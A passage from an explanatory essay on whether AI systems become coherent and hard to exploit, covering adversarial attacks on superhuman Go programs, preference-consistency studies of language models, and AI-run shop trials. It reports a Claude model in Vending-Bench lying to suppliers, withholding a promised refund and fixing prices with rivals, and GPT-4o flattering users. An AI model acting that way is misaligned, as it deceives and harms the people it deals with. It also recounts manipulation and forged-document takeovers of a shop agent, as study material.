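Omohundro's system would repair only the weaknesses that pass the repair rule. Bales argues that many would fail it, because a weakness does no harm if nobody exploits it. Democracies, like company boards, survive with a weakness of this kind, even though states compete for money and military power. If one government prefers X to Y, the next Y to Z, and a third Z to X, the country can pay for each change and end up where it began.

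Armstrong and colleagues add that people are hard to exploit repeatedly, even though they are not expected utility maximisers. Salespeople can sell them overpriced extended warranties, but few people keep losing money to the same obvious trick. An AI system that was similarly good at limiting its losses would have little reason to rebuild its preferences.

These arguments are about repairing weaknesses one at a time, but a system might be able to repair many at once. Suppose it has 1,000 weaknesses. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making it lose 100 units, and repairing any one takes 1 unit. The expected loss from each is 0.1 units, so none is worth repairing separately. But the expected loss from all of them is 100 units. If the system could remove them all for 50 units by giving every outcome a consistent value, it should do so. Omohundro's forecast is most plausible if general repairs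 like this exist.

Exploiters can also make a weakness more likely to be exploited. Bales mentions that an adversary could obtain a system's source code. The adversary could then search the code for the most profitable weakness instead of finding one by chance, so weaknesses that had seemed too obscure to matter would become dangerous.

A general repair can have drawbacks. An expected utility maximiser gives up anything its utility function omits whenever this brings a small gain elsewhere, so Armstrong and colleagues think a system might avoid becoming one in case the function omits something it values. Suppose becoming a maximiser would save the system 2% of its resources but carry a 5% chance of permanently losing values that make up 60% of what it cares about. The expected loss of 3% outweighs the saving. To preserve cooperation, systems in a group might also agree not to become maximisers.

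Full expected utility maximisation also requires a lot of computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the world can combine in more than a billion ways, and 300 can combine in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent cannot add up the value of an action over so many states, and if it describes the world more coarsely, it ignores details that may matter. Bales mentions a related argument that more intelligent agents could be less consistent, because they notice more distinctions and form more complicated preferences.

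A system with limited computing power can still aim for partial protection against exploitation. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes logical induction, a method that sets prices at which traders can buy or sell mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method guarantees that no trader who uses a practical amount of computation and risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits. The system can still lose some money to such traders, and the guarantee does not cover traders with unlimited computing power.

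Bales proposes a weaker forecast, that AI systems may come to act like expected utility maximisers in situations they often meet, or where someone is likely to exploit them, but remain inconsistent elsewhere. This is close to what Omohundro said evolution does for animals, except that a system that looks ahead could also prepare for likely attacks before they happen.

Even a perfectly coherent system would remain vulnerable to threats. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a possible defence: the system comes to value revenge, even when revenge sets back its other goals, and tells its rivals so. This might deter them, but it would do so by changing what the system values, not by making its preferences more consistent.

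### Natural selection or breeding

If AI systems do not improve themselves, the outcome depends on what makes some of them more common than others. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, developers build new ones from successful old ones, and some spread more than others. He argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

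Hendrycks's argument doesn't imply that AI systems will become more rational in Omohundro's sense. Natural selection favours whatever helps a system spread. If customers keep using an assistant because it flatters them, the assistant can become common even if its preferences are circular.

Other researchers have argued that AI will not want to dominate people, because it is not a product of natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich discuss this dispute and compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Farmers can choose to breed docile animals, and developers can likewise keep the AI systems that obey them and discard the rest. They accept that AI could become dangerous if it "went feral", reproducing and competing without human control.

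In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry reports that three biologists and AI scholars have since warned about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, disputing the more reassuring view that he and Friederich had defended. He has submitted a reply to the same journal.

Breeding can preserve weaknesses that natural selection would remove. A docile sheep is easy prey for a wolf, but the farmer can accept this if a fence keeps wolves out. AI developers may likewise tolerate a weakness that rarely affects their customers, or even want one. Thornley, for example, has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they will not resist being shut down.

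Breeders also have to see the traits they are selecting. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes have modelled an economy in which firms use AI to produce goods, including more AI. Some machines tilt production towards making more machines, at the expense of efficiency. In their model, competition can favour the efficient machines if firms can tell what a machine is programmed to do, but otherwise the less efficient ones can spread and displace them.

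Suppose each efficient machine leads to 1.2 efficient machines a year later, and each wasteful one leads to 1.5 wasteful ones. If the two kinds start out equally common, the wasteful machines will outnumber the efficient ones by about nine to one after ten years. Buyers who could recognise the wasteful machines would stop buying them long before then. The farmer in Boudry and Friederich's comparison can recognise unwanted traits more easily than an AI developer can, because it is easier to see whether a sheep is docile than to predict what an AI system will do in a situation nobody has tested.

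Training may have a similar limit. Levine notes that developers mostly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But a trained agent often does not adopt the score as its own goal, especially in settings unlike those it trained in. Bales likewise suggests that AI systems may resemble expected utility maximisers mainly in situations similar to their training. If so, training would leave in place the weaknesses that never came up, and a developer or the system itself would have to look for them to remove them.

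### A flaw found before anyone exploited it

A result published in July 2026 showed that AI could carry out part of such a search. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a serious flaw in HAWK. HAWK was a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message) designed to remain secure against quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model found the attack in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the result.

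The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers usually measure this strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. A scheme that falls from 128 bits to 64, for example, becomes about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

Omohundro had predicted that machines would be better than people at finding such flaws. He recalled that fifteen researchers and graduate students had examined about 30 lines of code for about six months before anyone noticed an error. HAWK supports this part of his argument. Nobody was using the scheme, so no attacker could have profited from its flaw, and selection by losses could not have removed it. The search was also cheap for a proposed national standard. Spending $100,000 is worthwhile if it removes even a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million.

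Repairing itself would be a much bigger step for an AI system than finding this flaw. The model examined a design that other people had written and did not have to inspect or change its own workings. HAWK also came with an exact mathematical description, much like the formal model that Omohundro's self-improving system would have of itself. Today's AI systems have nothing comparable. Levine points out that even the engineers who design these systems often cannot follow how the systems reach their answers.

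Cryptographers also agree on what counts as breaking a signature scheme, whereas the disputes over Shah's robot and Grace's gym membership show that there is no such agreement on what counts as a weakness in a system's preferences. A system looking for its own weaknesses would have to decide which of its odd choices were mistakes and which reflected its values.

Finding flaws sooner helps defenders only if they find them before attackers do. If HAWK had become a standard, an attacker with a similar model could have run the same search and kept the result secret. HAWK's designers could withdraw it in a day because nobody depended on it yet. When developers find a weakness in an AI system that people already use, they have to repair it without creating another.

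## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The leading Go programs play far better than any human, yet they share a serious flaw that amateurs can learn to exploit. Developers have been trying since 2022 to repair it in programs that people already use.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

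Competition should be good at removing weaknesses in Go programs. Go is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so throwing away a won game is clearly a mistake. An attacker can only make legal moves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, add that Go has no fundamental trade-off between playing well in general and being hard to exploit. The programs also learn by competing, though only against themselves.

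### How a program learns from itself

Most of the research concerns KataGo, a strong open-source program created by David Wu. Its neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are promising and how likely each player is to win. The program then corrects these estimates by searching through promising moves and replies. In training, KataGo plays many games against itself (self-play), and the network learns to predict which moves the search chose and who won. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

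Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a KataGo network from December 2023 was superhuman with as few as 64 visits.

In theory, self-play could make a program unexploitable. Suppose a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. Training against itself, it learns that paper beats rock and switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. If each new version instead learns the best reply to the average of all earlier versions, that average approaches playing each move a third of the time. No opponent can expect to win more often than it loses against such a player. Mathematicians have proved that idealised self-play of this kind leads to unexploitable play in two-player zero-sum games.

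The proof assumes that the program finds the best reply at every step. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so a real program can examine only a tiny fraction of them and has to extrapolate from those to the rest.

### The ring-shaped group

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for mistakes that self-play had missed. They trained a second program, called an adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and get its estimates, but had no access to its internal workings.

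The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the adversary took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 20 days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained the adversary again.

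This time the adversary found the cyclic attack. It lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. An amateur would capture the small group first. Against a KataGo network from June 2022, the adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million.

The adversary is a poor Go player. Most amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats those amateurs. This cycle involves three players rather than one agent's preferences, but an exploiter can use it in a similar way, to beat the champion without being good at the game. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the attack and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

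Other programs had the same weakness. In comments on the 2023 post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the researchers reported that their adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak should never beat a superhuman program.

Wu suggested an explanation in the same discussion. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. The network might count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a chain of stones with two ends, but in a ring the total can go round again and count the same liberties twice. The network might then count eight liberties for a ring that has four, and the program would play as if it had plenty of time to save the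 group. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but left the other important features in place, KataGo evaluated them correctly.

Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a simple method of counting almost always works. A correct method would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn. By the repair rule, the correct method was not worth learning in self-play, because both players had the same blind spot and neither played to exploit it.

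### Training on known bad positions

Wu began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions containing rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that even without search, a network from May 2023 won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against this network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

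Tseng and colleagues then attacked a network from December 2023 that had trained on rings for a year. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They also trained an adversary starting from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It found a different attack, the "gift" attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones in a position where it would normally take one stone back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the delay brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo's network receives the moves this rule makes illegal as part of its input, but it still gives the stones away. Wu thinks the network learned to ignore the rule because this shape is usually harmless. He found that older networks misjudged the same positions,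 so the training on rings probably did not create this weakness.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to make KataGo form a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

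Replaying the old attacks would have suggested that the repairs had worked. Only a new adversary revealed how much of the weakness remained.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also ran their own arms race, starting from the June 2022 network. In each round, they trained the defender until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. They completed nine rounds, producing the final defender in January 2024.

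Unlike the cuckoos' hosts, this defender could train against each attack until it had almost mastered it before facing the next. With 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary. It also kept its defences against earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round.

The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It used another variant of the cyclic attack, with a very small group inside the ring. Some earlier defenders had seemed much stronger because the adversaries trained against them had made little progress. But the ninth adversary beat those defenders, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had merely got stuck in training.

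An outside attacker would not have followed the nine rounds, so the researchers also trained a new adversary that had not trained against the earlier defenders. It took less than 5% of the computing used to train the final defender, and it won 81% of games against that defender at 512 visits. It also used a ring, and human players see only slight differences between these rings, which don't make them much harder to defend against.

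The repairs may also have made the defender worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of games to the network it had started from. Tseng and colleagues had prioritized resistance to attacks over general strength, and other changes to the training may have contributed to the losses. Even if Go has no fundamental trade-off between resistance and strength, a developer with limited computing power may face one.

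### A different architecture

One suspicion was that convolutional networks were poorly suited to recognising rings. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* thought retraining such a network might just move the vulnerability around, "like squeezing a balloon".

Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. They trained it only on its own games, so it could not have picked up the weakness from a convolutional program's play. The transformer program won two of three games against Go professionals, and the researchers estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits.

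The new transformer program lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Including its earlier training against KataGo, the adversary had used more than four times as much computing as the transformer program.

The result counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutions, though a different network could still learn a faulty shortcut from the same lack of examples. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The original adversary's success rate averaged 70.44% before the change, and the mixed network is significantly less vulnerable to it. Tseng and colleagues note that the network still misjudges some rings. Since KataGo also learned to resist the original adversary, training a new adversary against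 the mixed network would be a better test.

### Why the repairs do not generalise

Tseng and colleagues identify two problems: each repair protects against too few variants of an attack, and self-play provides too little variety. The second could explain why so many programs have the weakness, since they all learn mainly by playing copies of themselves. The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers ruled out convolutions as the cause and consider self-play a likely remaining candidate, but accept that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally.

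Lack of exposure cannot be the whole explanation, because the defenders met thousands of rings in training and still misjudged new ones. A ring can be large or small, and the group inside it may be safe, doomed or undecided. Either group may also be racing to capture another. If rings differed in ten such ways, with two possibilities for each, there would be 1,024 kinds. Fixing one kind per round would leave 1,015 unfixed after nine rounds. Real repairs cover more than one kind, but the attacker needs to find only one kind that they missed.

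Wu gave a similar account in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026). He said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". People can often grasp the idea from a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of many combinations and can still fail on a rare one.

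The attacker also has an advantage because the target does not change. One commenter on the 2023 post argued that if someone found a winning line by querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, it would be debatable whether that person had really beaten him. But Carlsen could study a defeat and change his play before the next game, while a fixed copy of KataGo can lose to the same trick every time. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

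They also suggest training against a wider range of attacks, which requires ways to find attacks with less computing. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so each repair took relatively little once the developers had an example of the attack. Other training methods, such as maintaining a population of different strategies, might find rings without anyone pointing them out.

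### Harder to exploit at deep search

The repairs made some attacks harder. The fresh adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training had stopped helping. Another new adversary also failed when the defender searched deeply. The original adversary, by contrast, had quickly become effective against the undefended network even when that network searched more deeply. The table's computing figure for each adversary includes the training of any earlier version it started from.

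| Program attacked | Adversary's computing, as a share of the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no defence) | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round defender, ninth adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
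| Nine-round defender, fresh adversary | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |

The adversary of December 2023 formed nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, which suggests that training had left the adversary fewer weaknesses to exploit. Yet the May 2024 adversary did better against a network with more training on rings. Defending with deeper search also takes a lot of computation. Against the strongest adversaries, the defended programs needed more search to win than they needed to beat copies of themselves.

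KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026. Shin began the deciding game with a two-stone advantage and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Most observers still expected him to lose. He won that game by avoiding fights and securing territory, without using a ring. The adversaries that beat KataGo did not start with extra stones.

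Later that summer, KataGo switched to a new transformer design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". Tseng and colleagues had left open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would not have the weakness. Better analysis of ordinary games can't show whether this is so, because KataGo was already superhuman at ordinary games when it lost to the first ring. Training a new adversary against the new network would be a better test.

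## Language models that choose, trade and negotiate

A new adversary can show whether a Go program still has its old weakness, because the game has a clear winner. Language models are harder to test. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People now use these models to compare investments, buy goods and negotiate prices. Few of these tasks have a single right answer, but researchers can check whether a model's choices are consistent, and customers can find out how far they can exploit it.

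### Do newer models choose more coherently?

Researchers often test models by having them choose between two options at a time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 imagined outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then combined the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, compared with a quarter for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes.

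This rise in coherence looks like the result Omohundro forecast, but it happened as the models' general ability rose, not because they rewrote themselves to escape exploiters. Greater coherence also did not give them values that anyone had intended. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, also found that larger models tended to score higher on tests from six fields. The scores cover much more than resistance to exploitation. Some come from questionnaires about how much the respondent enjoys thinking, and a model can answer those ideally and still be easy to cheat.

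Combining a model's answers from both orders of the options can also hide a weakness. If the model always picks the first option, its answers cancel out and it appears indifferent. A seller who chooses the order could still exploit this habit by putting their preferred option first.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured such effects separately. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated returns and risks, answering with a single letter and no reasoning. Every model favoured an investment with both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. The table gives some of their other results, on scales where 1 is a perfect score.

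| Model | Ranks three investments without a cycle | Treats identical investments alike | Ignores a clearly worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

GPT-4o's score of 0.009 means that it chose the same letter about 99.5% of the time when the two investments were identical. Buchanan and Foster note that this does no harm, since the investor gets the same thing either way. The last column matters more, and Gemma 4's score there corresponds to a fifteen-fold change in the odds, enough to turn an even choice between two investments into one of 94 to 6. A fund manager who knew how a client's model reacted could add a poor third fund to the menu to steer the model towards whichever good fund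 charged more. This would work only if the model had been close to indifferent between the good funds, so the loss on each choice would usually be small.

Llama 3.1, a small, older model, has the best scores in the last two columns, probably in part because it responds weakly to everything. The same improvement in an investment changes Gemma 4's internal score for that investment nearly forty times as much as it changes Llama 3.1's.

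Training can fix one of these weaknesses and worsen another. Buchanan and Foster then trained two copies of Llama 3.1 to have particular attitudes to risk, and both came to treat identical investments almost perfectly alike. The nearly risk-neutral copy also got better at ignoring a worse third option, scoring 0.948, but the more cautious copy got worse at it, scoring 0.800.

The order of the options matters even more in moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. They used seven kinds of wrong at six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, a single ranking matched the model's likelier answer to every question. The model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every question in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from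 GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok went from ranking physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs to ranking it as the second least bad. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking, but in each case it matched none of that model's individual sets of answers.

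Chawla, Thompson and Young's *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that the cycles may come from a mixture of several consistent rankings within a model. Seven models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Random slips around a single ranking could not explain the cycles, even with order and wording fixed, and a mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. Such a model resembles the company board whose votes form a cycle although each member's ranking is transitive. Wasson and colleagues, however, required an exact fit and found that a mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. Chawla and colleagues asked instead which description predicted better, so both results can be right.

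#### Budgets and bets

Economists also test consistency by changing prices. Suppose a shopper has $12. When apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, she buys 2 apples and 5 loaves. When the prices are swapped, she buys 5 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, she could have bought the other basket for $9 and kept $3. If she always wants more, no stable preferences explain both purchases. She scores 9/12, or 0.75, on the usual efficiency scale.

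*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5's average consistency score was above 0.997. In an experiment with 154 people, used in *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026), the average was 0.870 and only 20 people were fully consistent. But the people had a harder test, with three goods and 50 budgets. GPT-3.5 had two goods and fewer budgets, which leaves less room for contradictions. *Revealed Rationality* also cites a study in which telling a model to act as an expert, such as an economist, made its choices less consistent.

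Tests of beliefs look for Dutch books. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether models follow three rules. An event should have the same probability however the question describes it, it should never be less likely than a special case of itself, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on a version of the second rule by checking whether they rated two things together as more likely than one of them alone. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never did this, while Mistral Large did it 10% of the time. But each of the five models failed 28% to 33% of checks on whether a probability moved in the right direction as a related quantity changed.

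The loss depends on the size of the inconsistency. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60%, but its forecasts after tonight's news will average 50% across everything the news might say. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that the largest share of the model's wealth a bettor can be certain of taking is

D / (1 + D)

where D is the gap between the two forecasts. Here D is 0.1, so the bettor can take about 9%. The result concerns only whether the forecasts agree with each other, and a model that loses money this way may still predict the weather well.

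#### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before answering seems to help models choose more rationally. Andrews describes a study in which Tak and colleagues tested models against von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. They found widespread violations, but models that reasoned at greater length did far better. Reasoning may also change what a model prefers. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were risk-averse when they had to answer at once, whereas *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models tend to pick the option that pays the most money on average.

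But longer reasoning also tends to come with less predictable mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times and measured how much of their error came from variation between attempts rather than from repeating the same mistake. This share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though this second trend was less clear.

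A model can be erratic in this sense without having circular preferences, and a customer can still exploit it by asking repeatedly. If a shop's model agrees to an unreasonable discount 5% of the time, someone who asks in 20 separate conversations has a 64% chance of getting it. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many attempts removes much of the variation. A shop could average its model's attempts before replying to a customer, but not after agreeing to a price.

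Newer and larger models are better at ranking options without cycles, especially when they have time to reason, but irrelevant details still affect many models' choices.

### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that this kind of progress has a limit. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected value, while a language model picks words by how likely they are to come next. Goldstein claims this difference guarantees incoherent answers, however capable the model becomes.

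Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 40% when asked about A, 40% when asked about B and 80% when asked whether either is true. These probabilities are coherent, but if the model always gives its more likely answer, it will answer "no" to the first two questions and "yes" to the third, which is inconsistent. Goldstein argues that the same problem affects a model's stated probabilities, exposing it to Dutch books, and its choices between actions, exposing it to money pumps.

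The company board example shows how this could happen with choices. A model might assign a one-third probability to each of the three members' rankings being the right one to answer from. If it then always gives the more likely answer, its choices will form the same cycle as the board's.

The example works only if the model is very unsure what to prefer. Goldstein assumes that an ideal model would be uncertain about claims of this kind, and that its word probabilities would reflect what sentences mean. Suppose instead that a model puts 99% on one ranking and 1% on its reverse. If it always gives the more likely answer, its choices never form a cycle. If it picks each answer at random according to these probabilities, as chatbots usually do, its choices form a cycle in about 1% of sets of three options. The rate rises to 9% at 90% confidence and 25% at 50% confidence.

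The measurements fit this picture better than the idea of a large, unavoidable weakness. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of cases, and Buchanan and Foster found none in GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Goldstein may be right that no such model can be perfectly coherent, but that doesn't establish how much a trader could gain by exploiting the incoherence.

Goldstein also accepts that his results mainly concern separate conversations. Within one conversation, a model can see what it has already chosen and refuse the trade that would complete the cycle, much as Thornley's rule requires. To run the money pump, a trader would have to start a new conversation for each trade or deal with several copies of the model that spend from the same account. A company that runs many copies of a shopping assistant could give traders that opportunity. Andrews cites researchers who found that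 models' incoherent probabilities and circular preferences were directly exploitable. But customers who set out to exploit a model have found easier ways.

### A shop run by Claude

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, which they nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers over the office chat system, while people did the physical work. Over about a month, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

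Claudius made some mistakes without anyone exploiting it. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero, although employees could get it free from a nearby fridge.

Customers caused other losses by talking Claudius into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. The shop's worth fell most sharply when it bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

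Experience did little to improve Claudius's decisions. An employee asked why the shop offered staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed this was a problem and said it would stop issuing discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Running a shop does not normally retrain a language model, so a loss can improve the model's later decisions only if it keeps a record of the loss, reads it and acts on it.

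Anthropic and Andon Labs made the improvements themselves in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. They switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius better records of its customers and costs. They also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added a second AI agent as its chief executive. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London.

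The new chief executive was not much stricter than Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic thought compulsory procedures had helped more. The trial doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and rules all changed during the same months.

Customers also found new tactics. One employee persuaded Claudius that the staff had elected him chief executive. Another almost got it to agree to buy onions later at a fixed price, a kind of deal that US law bans. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters used forged company documents to take control away from the AI chief executive. The shop gave away nearly all its stock, bought a PlayStation and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

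Checking costs before quoting a price stops a model from selling below cost by mistake, but it does not stop the model from following a forged order from its owners to give everything away. A human shopkeeper could check such an order with the owners in person, but Claudius had only messages and documents, which are easy to fake.

### When both sides use agents

Shops will increasingly deal with AI agents instead of people. In November 2025, Microsoft released a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace, in which some AI agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. Microsoft's researchers ran experiments with 100 customers and 300 businesses selling things such as restaurant meals and home improvements.

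The customers' agents could make close to the best possible purchases when the search tool gave them the most suitable businesses. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and often worse still when they had more results to choose from, because most contacted only a few businesses. They also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. The researchers estimated that replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

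If a buyer's agent accepts the first reasonable offer, a business that asks $20 immediately beats one that asks $15 a moment later. Businesses would then spend money on replying faster instead of lowering their prices. Sellers compete on whatever the buyer notices, as with the hotels that hide their parking charges.

The Microsoft team also let some sellers cheat, for example by inventing credentials or reviews. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic, but the most aggressive tactic diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest seller. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that malicious instructions had become much less likely to get past leading models' safeguards, although its testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they had examined.

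Ordinary sales techniques may be a more lasting problem. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, review research on models as buyers. The studies they cite found that newer and larger models have steadier preferences, but that models are easier to nudge than people. Shopping agents can concentrate their purchases on a few products, and a model update can substantially shift sellers' market shares. A seller who finds a nudge that works on a popular model can therefore use it on everyone who shops with that model, whereas human shoppers differ in what sways them.

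Stronger models can also use their skill against weaker ones. In Project Deal, an experiment Anthropic described in 2026, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees and completed 186 deals. Employees represented by a stronger model got better prices. Those with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, and people who don't notice a loss have no reason to pay for a better agent.

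Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Some of the suppliers overcharge or cheat. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, more than any earlier model. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to make money. It bargained hard with suppliers, but it also lied to them about rival offers, promised a customer a refund that it never sent, and agreed on prices with the operators of competing machines.

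Less than a year earlier, Claudius, also a Claude model, had been giving away tungsten cubes because people asked for them. The two trials differ in more than the model, since the simulation had a clear goal and no reporters with forged documents. Still, Opus 4.6's results show that later models could protect a profit when clearly instructed to pursue one. They also show that a seller's agent that is harder to exploit may be more likely to exploit others.

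### What users reward

When a model runs a shop at a loss, the owner can see the loss in the accounts and has a reason to replace the model. Most chatbot users have no such record, and they judge an answer when they read it, often long before they could find out whether it was good advice.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. The model praised poor ideas, and OpenAI later said it had also reinforced people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update after three days and published an explanation of what had gone wrong.

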